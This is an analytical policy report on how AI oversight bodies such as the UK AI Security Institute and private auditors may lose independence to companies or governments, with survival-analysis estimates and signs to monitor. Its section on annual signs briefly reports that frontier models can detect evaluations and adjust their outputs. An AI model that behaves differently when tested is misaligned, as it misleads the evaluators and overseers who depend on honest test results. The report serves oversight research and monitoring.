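In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute, and the government told it to concentrate on security risks and leave out bias and free speech. Its main work is still to test models before release, with the developers' permission. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but say that it relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

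That goodwill failed in September 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 9 | News outlets report that Anthropic has declined to submit its latest model to AISI |
| September 22 | OpenAI and Anthropic release more new models |
| September 24 | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government has tested them |
| October 11 | The Telegraph reports that the White House has dropped the request |

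The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention match the time between the two newspaper reports, but the interruption was longer for Anthropic. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported the company's first refusal 32 days before the White House relented. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted the September 22 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

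It is unclear whether the company or the government caused the first refusal. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Anthropic had limited the model, Mythos 5.1, to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. An American official told Politico that the government's policy had been to review every new frontier model first, to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. If so, Anthropic may have been following the policy before the public knew about it.

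The White House's request was an unusual form of political control because it came from a government that AISI does not answer to and affected AISI's access to models instead of its findings. Fixed terms for AISI's directors and a guaranteed budget would not have prevented the loss of access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the original decision as a request, so the companies were not choosing between an American law and a British one. If Britain made access compulsory, they might have to choose, and a company could respond by releasing its models later in Britain or not at all.

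These reports give no sign that the companies wanted gentler tests or that AISI softened anything to get the models back. For capture by industry, AISI is therefore a censored case after three years. But its staff now know that access can disappear within days. A company can withdraw its models without breaking any law, much as a bank could take its fees to another supervisor, and AISI would then lose much of its most useful work. That gives AISI a reason to phrase its next unwelcome finding carefully, even if no company has threatened it.

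Comparing AISI's results with CAISSI's on the same models could reveal such caution, but CAISSI has stopped publishing. The two bodies' troubles are also connected through Cairncross, who had been helping to manage CAISSI and runs the Office of the National Cyber Director, which made the request to withhold models from AISI.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should do more work that doesn't require early access, such as research on how to verify what AI developers are doing, which would make it less dependent on the companies. They also want the institute to support Britain's private assurance industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This could create a new conflict of interest, because an institute that helps British audit firms win customers may hesitate to say that their audits are poor.

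### People who move between government and AI companies

AISI pays less than the private sector but has still attracted skilled technical staff, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Patent examiners were lenient toward their future employers, which is a reason for concern about AI testers, especially as testers have fewer possible employers. But if AI companies mainly want to hire people who are good at finding faults, testers have a reason to be strict, as the SEC's lawyers were.

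To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to count staff movements and examine the decisions those staff made. Lucca and colleagues collected online CVs for staff at the bank regulators. Doing the same for AISI and CAISI would be much easier because both are small and only three years old. A researcher could list everyone who has worked at either body and record where they came from, where they went and which companies' models they tested.

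Birhane and colleagues made a much rougher count using 100 news articles about AI regulation. They found 10 prominent cases of people with conflicting public and private roles, which they classed as revolving-door cases. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the 10, an official still owned part of a company while in office. These cases concern senior people in government generally, so they don't show how many testers leave for AI companies.

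Such a conflict arose in Britain in 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. On September 2, his appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs became public, and he planned to keep both jobs. ARIA does not oversee AI companies, but much of the research it funds involves AI.

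Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister. The letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this "a clear conflict of interest". Onwurah asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by excluding the person from certain decisions. Clifford decided to resign on September 6. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clifford said the Anthropic job might become a distraction from ARIA's work, while the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced the decision. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

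McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied on September 18. Officials had learned of the Anthropic job on July 31 and in August had agreed safeguards that barred Clifford from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and from using ARIA's information to help the company. McDonald let Clifford remain as chair until November 6 under stricter conditions. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways the department could handle conflicts of interest better, but did not say in the letter whether any conflict would be too serious for such safeguards.

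Officials had about a month to consider the arrangement in private and approved it, but it ended less than a week after it became public. This suggests that publicity was a stronger check than the internal review, although Clifford doesn't mention pressure in his own account. Nothing in the letters shows that ARIA favoured Anthropic, so the case is evidence about the government's conflict-of-interest rules rather than about capture.

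AISI has also shared senior staff with the government it belongs to. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with building the institute, setting up AI Growth Zones and supporting work on economic growth. The dual role gave AISI direct access to the prime minister, which probably helped it get money and attention. It also meant that the person leading AISI's technical testing of AI was advising on how the country could profit from AI. Leung gave up both jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

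### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt so far to catalogue industry influence on AI policy. They first listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five groups. Some are familiar, such as lobbying, revolving doors and bribery. Others are much broader, including exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining that rules are unfair and breaking existing laws.

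They then looked for these mechanisms in two sets of news articles. The first had 25 articles, drawn at random from 100 that experts had collected on capture. For the second, the researchers searched for news on AI policy around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles with relevant words in their titles, picked out 181 by hand and sampled 75.

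Two researchers read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. Only 11 articles, all in the second set, had none.

The method has several weaknesses. Before discussion, the two readers agreed completely on just 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but such low agreement suggests that another team might have counted quite differently. The choice of articles also mattered a great deal.

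| Share of articles that mention it | Articles collected by experts (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |

The figure of 249 can't be turned into a rate of capture, because a rate needs a denominator, such as the number of officials who could have moved to industry or the number of decisions an overseer made. News articles don't supply one, because journalists report a minister's move to an AI company but don't report the hundreds of officials who stay. The Reuters articles also cover just 11 months, around events where companies and governments were especially active.

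The number of capture mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, or Reuters may have started to write about their tactics more often. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Most of their mechanisms are also things companies do, not changes in an overseer's decisions. The list is a useful guide to where to look for capture, but it doesn't support their conclusion that capture is already an emergency.

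Dickinson, citing work by Thomas Metcalf, argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions describe frontier AI well. This reason to expect capture in AI doesn't depend on counting news stories, but it concerns only the risk of capture, not how soon it would happen.

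### Auditors that the companies will hire

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on September 29, 2026, added private auditors to frontier AI oversight. It asked developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have outsiders assess whether those controls work. In December, the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to the dates given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

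| By December 31, 2026 | By January 31, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls |
| Hire an external auditor | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | |

The commitments are voluntary. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The White House hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News. The internal teams will be in much the same position as Boeing's authorized representatives, because the company whose work they check will pay and manage them. Unlike Boeing's representatives, they won't have a regulator to report to.

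Companies will also write the minimum standards for their own controls. Dickinson warns that companies often promote their existing practices as the standard for everyone. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own standard could give a good report to a company whose standard is weak.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its review. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality checks.

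Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if the government required accreditation. Asking for that requirement fits Stigler's argument that firms seek regulation to keep out new rivals. But anyone can check Desai's criticism against the text of the accord, and it holds whether or not Schellman would profit from the requirement.

A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies will no longer be able to avoid a bad report by cancelling the audit. But if they can still choose the auditor, they can look for a lenient one, as polluting plants did in Gujarat.

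A company can also control what outsiders learn from an honest assessment. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had given it internal data and documents. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research caused most of the increase. The published version left out material that Anthropic considered commercially sensitive.

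A Commons committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on December 4. In the refusal letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's head of UK and Ireland said the missing information could help other developers move faster, and accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that giving the report to a committee in confidence would not make it public (Byrne, 2026).

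METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic calls serious, so it was not a lenient assessor in this case. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But Parliament has to trust METR and Anthropic about evidence it can't see, and a less careful assessor could work under the same terms.

### Who would audit the auditors?

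The most detailed proposal for fixing these problems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came eight months before the accord. It describes a system in which private auditors get secure access to a company's confidential information and examine the whole company as well as its models. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, with more access and less reliance on the company's word, for the leading ones. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

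They propose protecting auditors' independence through compulsory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and audit firms. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. This rule would be easier to enforce if auditors kept the drafts and recorded every change a company requested.

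Under the proposal, an accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI systems, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company, so they share some of Desai's interest in accreditation. Their call for new payment models and a body to discipline auditors is less obviously in their employers' interest.

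Accreditation helps less if companies can still choose their own auditors. Suppose there are five accredited auditors, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to overlook a particular fault. A company assigned one at random has a 10% chance of a clean report. If it can sound out all five and hire the most lenient, and their attitudes are unrelated, its chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If stricter accreditation halves each auditor's chance to 5%, a company that can choose still has a 23% chance of a clean report, more than twice the 10% it would have if assigned one of the original auditors at random. In practice auditors wouldn't reveal their attitudes so openly, but a company can learn a good deal from their reputations and the audit scopes they propose.

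An AI counterpart of the PCAOB would also need protection from the government. Brundage and colleagues propose that the government give final approval to its standards, to make them legitimate. That would give politicians a way to weaken every audit at once, as the SEC's authority over the PCAOB does.

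## How many years might an AI oversight body keep its independence?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate, in years, of how long an AI oversight body will stay independent. Researchers have mostly described how the loss might happen. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) advises the institutes to be wary of capture but gives no timescale. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 15 of the 17 experts interviewed named agenda-setting as a channel for industry influence, but the paper doesn't cover how long such influence takes to work. Birhane and colleagues counted examples in news articles, but such counts don't yield a rate.

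The estimates here are this report's own, calculated from the dated cases in aviation, nuclear power, banking and auditing. They are rough because only nine cases are usable and some of the dates could be wrong by several years.

### From cases to years

Engineers use the same method to find out how long machine parts last. They divide the number of failures by the total time they watched all the parts, including those that never failed. *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis*, a textbook, shows that this formula still holds when some parts are working at the end of the test. For oversight bodies, it becomes

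hazard rate = documented losses of independence / total years observed.

If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the share of bodies still independent after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). Half of them have lost their independence after 0.693/*h* years, which is the median time.

Suppose five bodies lose their independence after 10, 12, 15, 20 and 28 years. Five losses in 85 years give a hazard rate of 5.9% a year and, if that rate is constant, a median of about 12 years. Suppose also that five similar bodies have each gone 20 years without a documented loss. These cases are censored, but their 100 years still count toward the total. Including them lowers the hazard rate to 5/185, or 2.7% a year, and raises the median to about 26 years.

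Five losses are too few for a precise answer. With *r* losses in *T* years, the usual 95% limits for the hazard rate are *χ*²(0.025; 2*r*)/2*T* and *χ*²(0.975; 2*r* + 2)/2*T*, where *χ*² is a value from a standard statistical table. In this example, the hazard rate could be from 0.9% to 6.3% a year, which corresponds to a median of 11 to 79 years.

### Why scandals make drift look fast

Most histories of capture begin with a scandal, so they leave out the regulators that had none. Imagine 100 identical bodies, all founded 20 years ago, with a true median of 26 years of independence. About 42 of them will have lost their independence by now, after nine years on average. A historian who studied only those 42 would put the median at about six years. Even if every date were correct, that estimate would be far too short, because it leaves out the 58 bodies that have stayed independent for all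 20 years.

Other errors make drift look slow, since leniency can go unnoticed for years before a scandal, if one ever comes.

### The calculation with real regulators

Four cases count as losses of independence to industry. For the two at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the count of years begins in 1996, when Congress ended the agency's duty to promote aviation. Where the record gives a range of dates, the table uses the midpoint.

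| Years until | Decisions first shifted | Insiders documented it | The public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, airline inspection | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| FAA, aircraft certification | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | 16.5 | 17.5 | 19 |
| Total | 40.5 | 57 | 64.5 |

Some entries in the table are more certain than others. The Transportation Department's inspector general (OIG) found that the FAA office had an "overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest. According to its timeline, the supervisor admitted during a second internal review in 2007 that he should have grounded the aircraft. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported the House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing", but the year in which this became a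 habit is uncertain. There is no reliable date for when insiders documented the problem at NISA, so the table repeats the public date.

Five regulators have no documented capture by industry. They include the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has gone 52 years without any on record, the audit regulator PCAOB (23 years), and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (14 years). Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) is counted for six years, up to the 2008 findings on Northern Rock. Those findings showed neglect but not capture.

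The fifth is Britain's Food Standards Agency, created in 2000 after a decade of food scares. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) describes how it declined to support ministers' claims about organic food and campaigners' claims about genetically modified food. It also argued against retailers' interests on food labelling, a responsibility that a new government took from it in 2010. That gives ten years without documented capture, and the five regulators together contribute 105 years.

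The table below gives the median in years, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Cases included | Decisions first shifted | Insiders documented it | The public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four losses to industry | 7 (3–26) | 10 (4–36) | 11 (4–41) |
| The four losses and five clean records | 25 (10–93) | 28 (11–103) | 29 (11–108) |
| The same nine cases, also counting losses to government | 12 (6–28) | 14 (7–31) | 14 (7–33) |

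Including the clean records raises the first estimate from 7 years to 25. The choice among the three dates then matters much less, because most of the years counted come from the clean records.

In the bottom row, political control also counts as a loss of independence. This adds the FSA after four years, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority after ten, the PCAOB after 23 and the NRC after 50. The count is generous in places, because the FSA's supervisors were following a policy the government had encouraged, and nobody has yet shown that the PCAOB's inspections or the NRC's judgements have changed. Even so, including losses to governments as well as companies doubles the number of bodies that lost independence and halves the median.

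### How fragile is the figure of 25 years?

Changing one assumption at a time moves the estimate a long way.

| Change | Median years until decisions first shift |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Count a 1987 accusation against the NRC as a loss | 15 |
| Count the FSA's treatment of Northern Rock as capture | 20 |
| Remove the last six years of each clean record | 20 |
| Start the Boeing clock in 2009, when the new delegation system was fully running | 23 |
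| Leave out NISA, which was never independent | 34 |
| Start both FAA clocks at its creation in 1958 | 38 |
| Add ten more regulators with 20 clean years each | 60 |

The NRC has the longest clean record, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that record is deserved. A House subcommittee accused the agency of behaving like an advocate for the nuclear industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Calls for Firing of Nuclear Commissioner*, the subcommittee adopted its report by three votes to two, on party lines. The report contained few new disclosures, and the NRC's chairman pointed out that nine of the country's 108 licensed plants were shut down for safety deficiencies at the time. That is reasonable evidence against capture, so the main calculation leaves the accusation out. But a sound estimate shouldn't change by ten years depending on whether it counts one disputed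 finding, especially one that the subcommittee would not have adopted if a single member had voted differently.

Removing six years from each clean record allows for leniency that the public hasn't discovered yet. In the four documented losses of independence, the public learned of the problem an average of six years after decisions shifted, so the last six years of a clean record are weak evidence that a regulator stayed independent.

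Nobody has also compiled a complete list of clean regulators, and these five are included because their histories bear on AI oversight for other reasons. A complete list would probably lengthen the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose staff described deference to banks, because no one knows when that deference began.

The calculation also covers only the first loss of independence, although an agency can recover and lose it again. The FAA tightened its rules after the Southwest affair became public in 2008. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* describes a later FAA report that confirmed many new claims about the agency's oversight of the same airline from 2018 to 2020. The report also found a close personal relationship between Southwest's chief executive and a former acting head of the agency. The reforms may have restored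 the agency's independence for about ten years, but one case can't establish how long independence usually lasts after reform.

### If the danger changes with age

The formula assumes that a body is as likely to lose its independence in its second year as in its twentieth. Bernstein's life cycle implies that the danger grows. Engineers handle parts that wear out with the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rate at age *t* is

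*h*(*t*) = *κλ*(*λt*)^(*κ*−1).

The hazard is constant when *κ* is 1, but when *κ* is 2 it doubles each time the body's age doubles. The table shows both versions applied to the ten invented bodies from the earlier example.

| | Constant hazard | Hazard that rises with age (*κ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 26 years | 23 years |
| Chance of loss in the first 5 years | 13% | 3% |
| Chance of loss between years 20 and 25, if still independent at 20 | 13% | 27% |

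The medians are close, but a rising hazard would justify different precautions from a constant one. If the hazard rises with age, a young institute is fairly safe and its government should plan a thorough review for its second decade, but if the hazard is constant, the review should happen sooner.

The danger could also peak early. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of abolition rose to a peak about five years after an agency began, then declined. Some scholars had expected the risk to be highest just after an agency's creation and to fall as it gathered supporters. Others thought the coalition that created an agency would protect it at first and then dissolve. In Carpenter and Lewis's explanation, politicians need time to learn whether an agency is faithful and competent, and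 they learn mostly from rare, bad events. Because closing an agency is difficult and hard to reverse, they wait for enough evidence before acting.

Political control may follow a similar path, since a government also needs time to discover that a testing body's findings are inconvenient. The US testing centre was given a new mission after 19 months, and a director was dismissed after about two and a half years. Nobody has tested whether capture by industry follows this pattern. In banking, the danger came in bursts that a smooth curve does not describe, and the housing boom mattered more than the supervisor's age.

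### A better study

Greasley and Hanretty's work shows how a larger study of independence could be done. They followed 723 British public bodies from 1985 to 2008 and recorded 420 terminations in 5,713 agency-years. That is a termination rate of 7.4% a year, or a median life of 9.4 years if the rate is constant.

The researchers used annual government directories rather than starting from famous closures, so the data included agencies that quietly survived as well as those that ended. They decided in advance what counted as an ending, including mergers and replacements, and checked doubtful cases in parliamentary records and news archives. They treated agencies that still existed in 2008 as censored. Each researcher separately classified every agency's main purpose. They agreed on 76% of the classifications and settled the rest by discussion.

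Greasley and Hanretty then used a model in which each feature of an agency multiplies its hazard rate. Other things being equal, regulators had about half the risk of bodies set up to represent interest groups. A similar study of capture could estimate how much voluntary access or company payment multiplies the risk. It would need far more than four losses, and researchers would have to read each agency's decisions to date its capture, which is much harder than checking when its name disappeared from a directory.

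The British figures measure how long agencies survive, not how long they stay independent. A government may close an agency because it is independent, and a captured agency may survive for decades because its industry defends it. But an agency's independence matters only until it closes. At a rate of 7.4% a year, 31% of agencies would close within five years, although regulators last longer. By Greasley and Hanretty's reasoning, even a new name can erase a body's reputation, and both AISI and its American counterpart have already changed theirs. NAIIC, the Fukushima inquiry, warned that changing a regulator's name and staff doesn't fix its underlying problems.

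### What is different about AI

Several features of AI oversight could speed up or slow the loss of independence. Researchers have measured some of these features' effects in other fields, but applying those results to AI takes judgement.

| Feature | Likely effect | Measured elsewhere | Judgement about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few employers | Faster | Nothing directly | Testers may not want to offend any of the handful of companies that could hire them |
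| Pay gaps and hiring booms | Faster | Patent examiners favoured future employers by 16 points when jobs were plentiful and 7.4 points when they were scarce | AI companies may reward skill instead, as law firms did with SEC lawyers |
| Voluntary access | Faster | Bank supervisors were more lenient toward banks that paid higher fees | Losing access to a model may influence a tester as losing a fee influences a supervisor |
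| Small staffs | Faster | Utility commissions with more staff cut rates more often | A small institute will rely more on the company's own engineers |
| Frequent test rounds | Faster | Recall risk was 21% higher after an inspector's second visit to a factory than after the first | Familiarity may build up with each round, not each year |
| Public attention | Mostly slower | Congress's budgets for most of the agencies studied fitted a theory of changing public attention | Interest in AI may last longer than interest in most regulation |
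| Frequent incidents | Slower | No direct measurement | Each incident may reveal leniency before it becomes a habit |

Voluntary access is probably the most important of these. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that the close collaboration institutes need for access also reduces willingness to pursue tougher enforcement. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* argues, more optimistically, that institutes can work closely with industry if they leave regulation to other agencies. That lowers the stakes for companies, but if a regulator relies on an institute's tests, companies have nearly as much reason to want those tests to be lenient as they would if the institute were the regulator.

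How often an institute tests models could greatly affect how long it stays independent. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, so a test soon goes out of date. American bank examiners return every 12 or 18 months. If familiarity depends on the number of rounds, an institute that tests a company's models every four months would become as familiar with the company in six to eight years as bank examiners do with a bank in 25. Frequent dealings also make an informal bargain easier to sustain in Martimort's model. But frequent rounds give an institute more chances to notice its own mistakes, and a new model may be different enough from the last one to keep testers alert.

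Public attention can also put an oversight body at risk. *The Politics of Agency Death* examined British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies their predecessors had created, especially those that received heavy media coverage. Meeting performance targets didn't protect them. Attention may therefore discourage companies from seeking favours from an AI institute but also make ministers more likely to close it.

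No one can add these effects up properly, but we can calculate what different totals would mean. If AI bodies have the same hazard rate as the older regulators, the median time to capture is 25 years. The median falls to 13 years at twice that rate and six years at four times, and rises to 50 years at half. Doubling seems a reasonable central guess, because most of the features push toward faster loss and Dickinson and others expect capture to be more likely in fast-moving, concentrated industries. At double the rate, an AI body that starts out independent has about a 24% chance of capture within five years and 42% within ten. The small number of cases alone would still allow a median anywhere from 5 to 46 years.

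The estimate is shorter if loss of independence includes political control. On that broader definition, the older regulators stayed independent for a median of 12 years, before any adjustment for AI. The American centre lost its independence after 19 months, and AISI has gone three years without a documented shift in its findings. Adding these two bodies lowers the median only to 11 years, because both are young and add little time to the data.

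### Staff who don't stay

An oversight body's staff may change much faster than its independence does. If a quarter of the staff leave every year, the share of the founding staff who remain after *n* years is 0.75^*n*.

| Years since founding | Founders left if 10% leave each year | Founders left if 25% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 73% | 42% |
| 5 | 59% | 24% |
| 10 | 35% | 6% |

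There seem to be no public turnover figures for AISI or its American counterpart, so the 25% rate is only an illustration. It is close to the 22.3% of resident inspectors who left the NRC's programme in one year in the 1990s, but well above the rate at bank regulators.

High turnover has mixed effects. An institute with 60 staff would lose 15 a year at this rate. If a third of them joined the companies it tests, those companies would employ about 15 of its former testers after three years. Remaining staff would then be negotiating access and discussing results with friends. New recruits, like rotated inspectors, would be less familiar with the companies but also less able to challenge them.

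### Were they ever independent?

There is a good case that AI oversight bodies began dependent, so measuring how quickly they lose independence misses the point. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AISI's mandate changed twice in its first 15 months, and that companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time, leaving the institute with no recourse. NISA, which was lenient from the beginning, shows where such a start can lead.

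A small change to the formula shows how much the starting point matters. Let *p* be the chance that a body is dependent from its first day. The chance that it is independent after *t* years is then

(1 − *p*)*e*^(−*ht*).

Suppose *p*, the chance that the body lacks independence from the start, is 50%, and the hazard rate is 2.7% a year, as for the older regulators. The chance that the body is independent after ten years is then 38%. Halving the hazard rate raises this to 44%, while halving *p* raises it to 57%. Drift would take about 25 years to reduce the chance of independence by half, the same reduction that a *p* of 50% causes at the start. If the hazard rate for AI is twice as high, drift would take about 13 years.

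The objection is therefore right about priorities for the first decade. A government that wants an independent tester should secure the tester's access to models, budget and freedom to publish before deciding how often to rotate its staff. Access is less of a concern for the EU AI Office because it has legal powers.

But a body can depend on companies without being lenient toward them, so it can still have independence to lose. AISI has relied on companies' goodwill from the start, yet nobody has published evidence that it softened a finding. The objection does change how to look for a loss of independence, because comparing a body's current work with its early work won't reveal leniency that was there from the beginning. Only an outside comparison, such as a second tester examining the same model, can detect that.

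### Signs to record every year

Leniency is easiest to detect when records begin before anyone suspects a problem. An AI oversight body, or someone monitoring it, could record the following each year.

| Sign | What to record | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Softer reports | Findings whose severity fell after a company saw the draft | The company corrected a factual error |
| Fewer serious findings | Serious findings per model tested | Models became safer, or recognised the test |
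| Disagreement with other testers | Results from two bodies on the same model | They used different methods |
| Slower publication | Days from test to report, and reports never published | Security concerns or a staff shortage |
| Weaker access | Major models tested before release, days allowed and refusals | The company released fewer models |
| Overruled staff | Cases where managers changed an examiner's conclusion, in each direction | The examiner was wrong |
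| Staff movement | Where leavers went and whose models they had tested | Companies wanted their skills |
| Control of money and posts | Budget changes, dismissals and changes of mandate | An ordinary change of policy |

The second sign needs care because an honest tester could report fewer problems each year while the models became no safer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that frontier models can detect evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs. Outdated methods could also reduce the number of problems found. Brundage and colleagues note that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months, so an auditor can follow a standard faithfully and still miss important problems.

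A single year's figures can also mislead. Suppose a body makes 12 findings a year and normally softens 10% of them for good reasons. It will soften three or more in about one year out of nine by chance. Softening three or more for several years in a row would be much harder to explain by chance.

For the last sign, *Who Can Say No?* proposes testing a body's independence by establishing who can remove its members and who pays them. The answers are usually documented and take an afternoon to check. The paper also offers a precedent for giving such checks influence without legal force. In Sweden, senior judges on a council called Lagrådet say publicly whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes. They can't stop the law, but a government that ignores them has to explain why in public. An outside panel could review an AI tester's yearly record in the same way, and would have more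 years to compare if the tester started keeping the record now.
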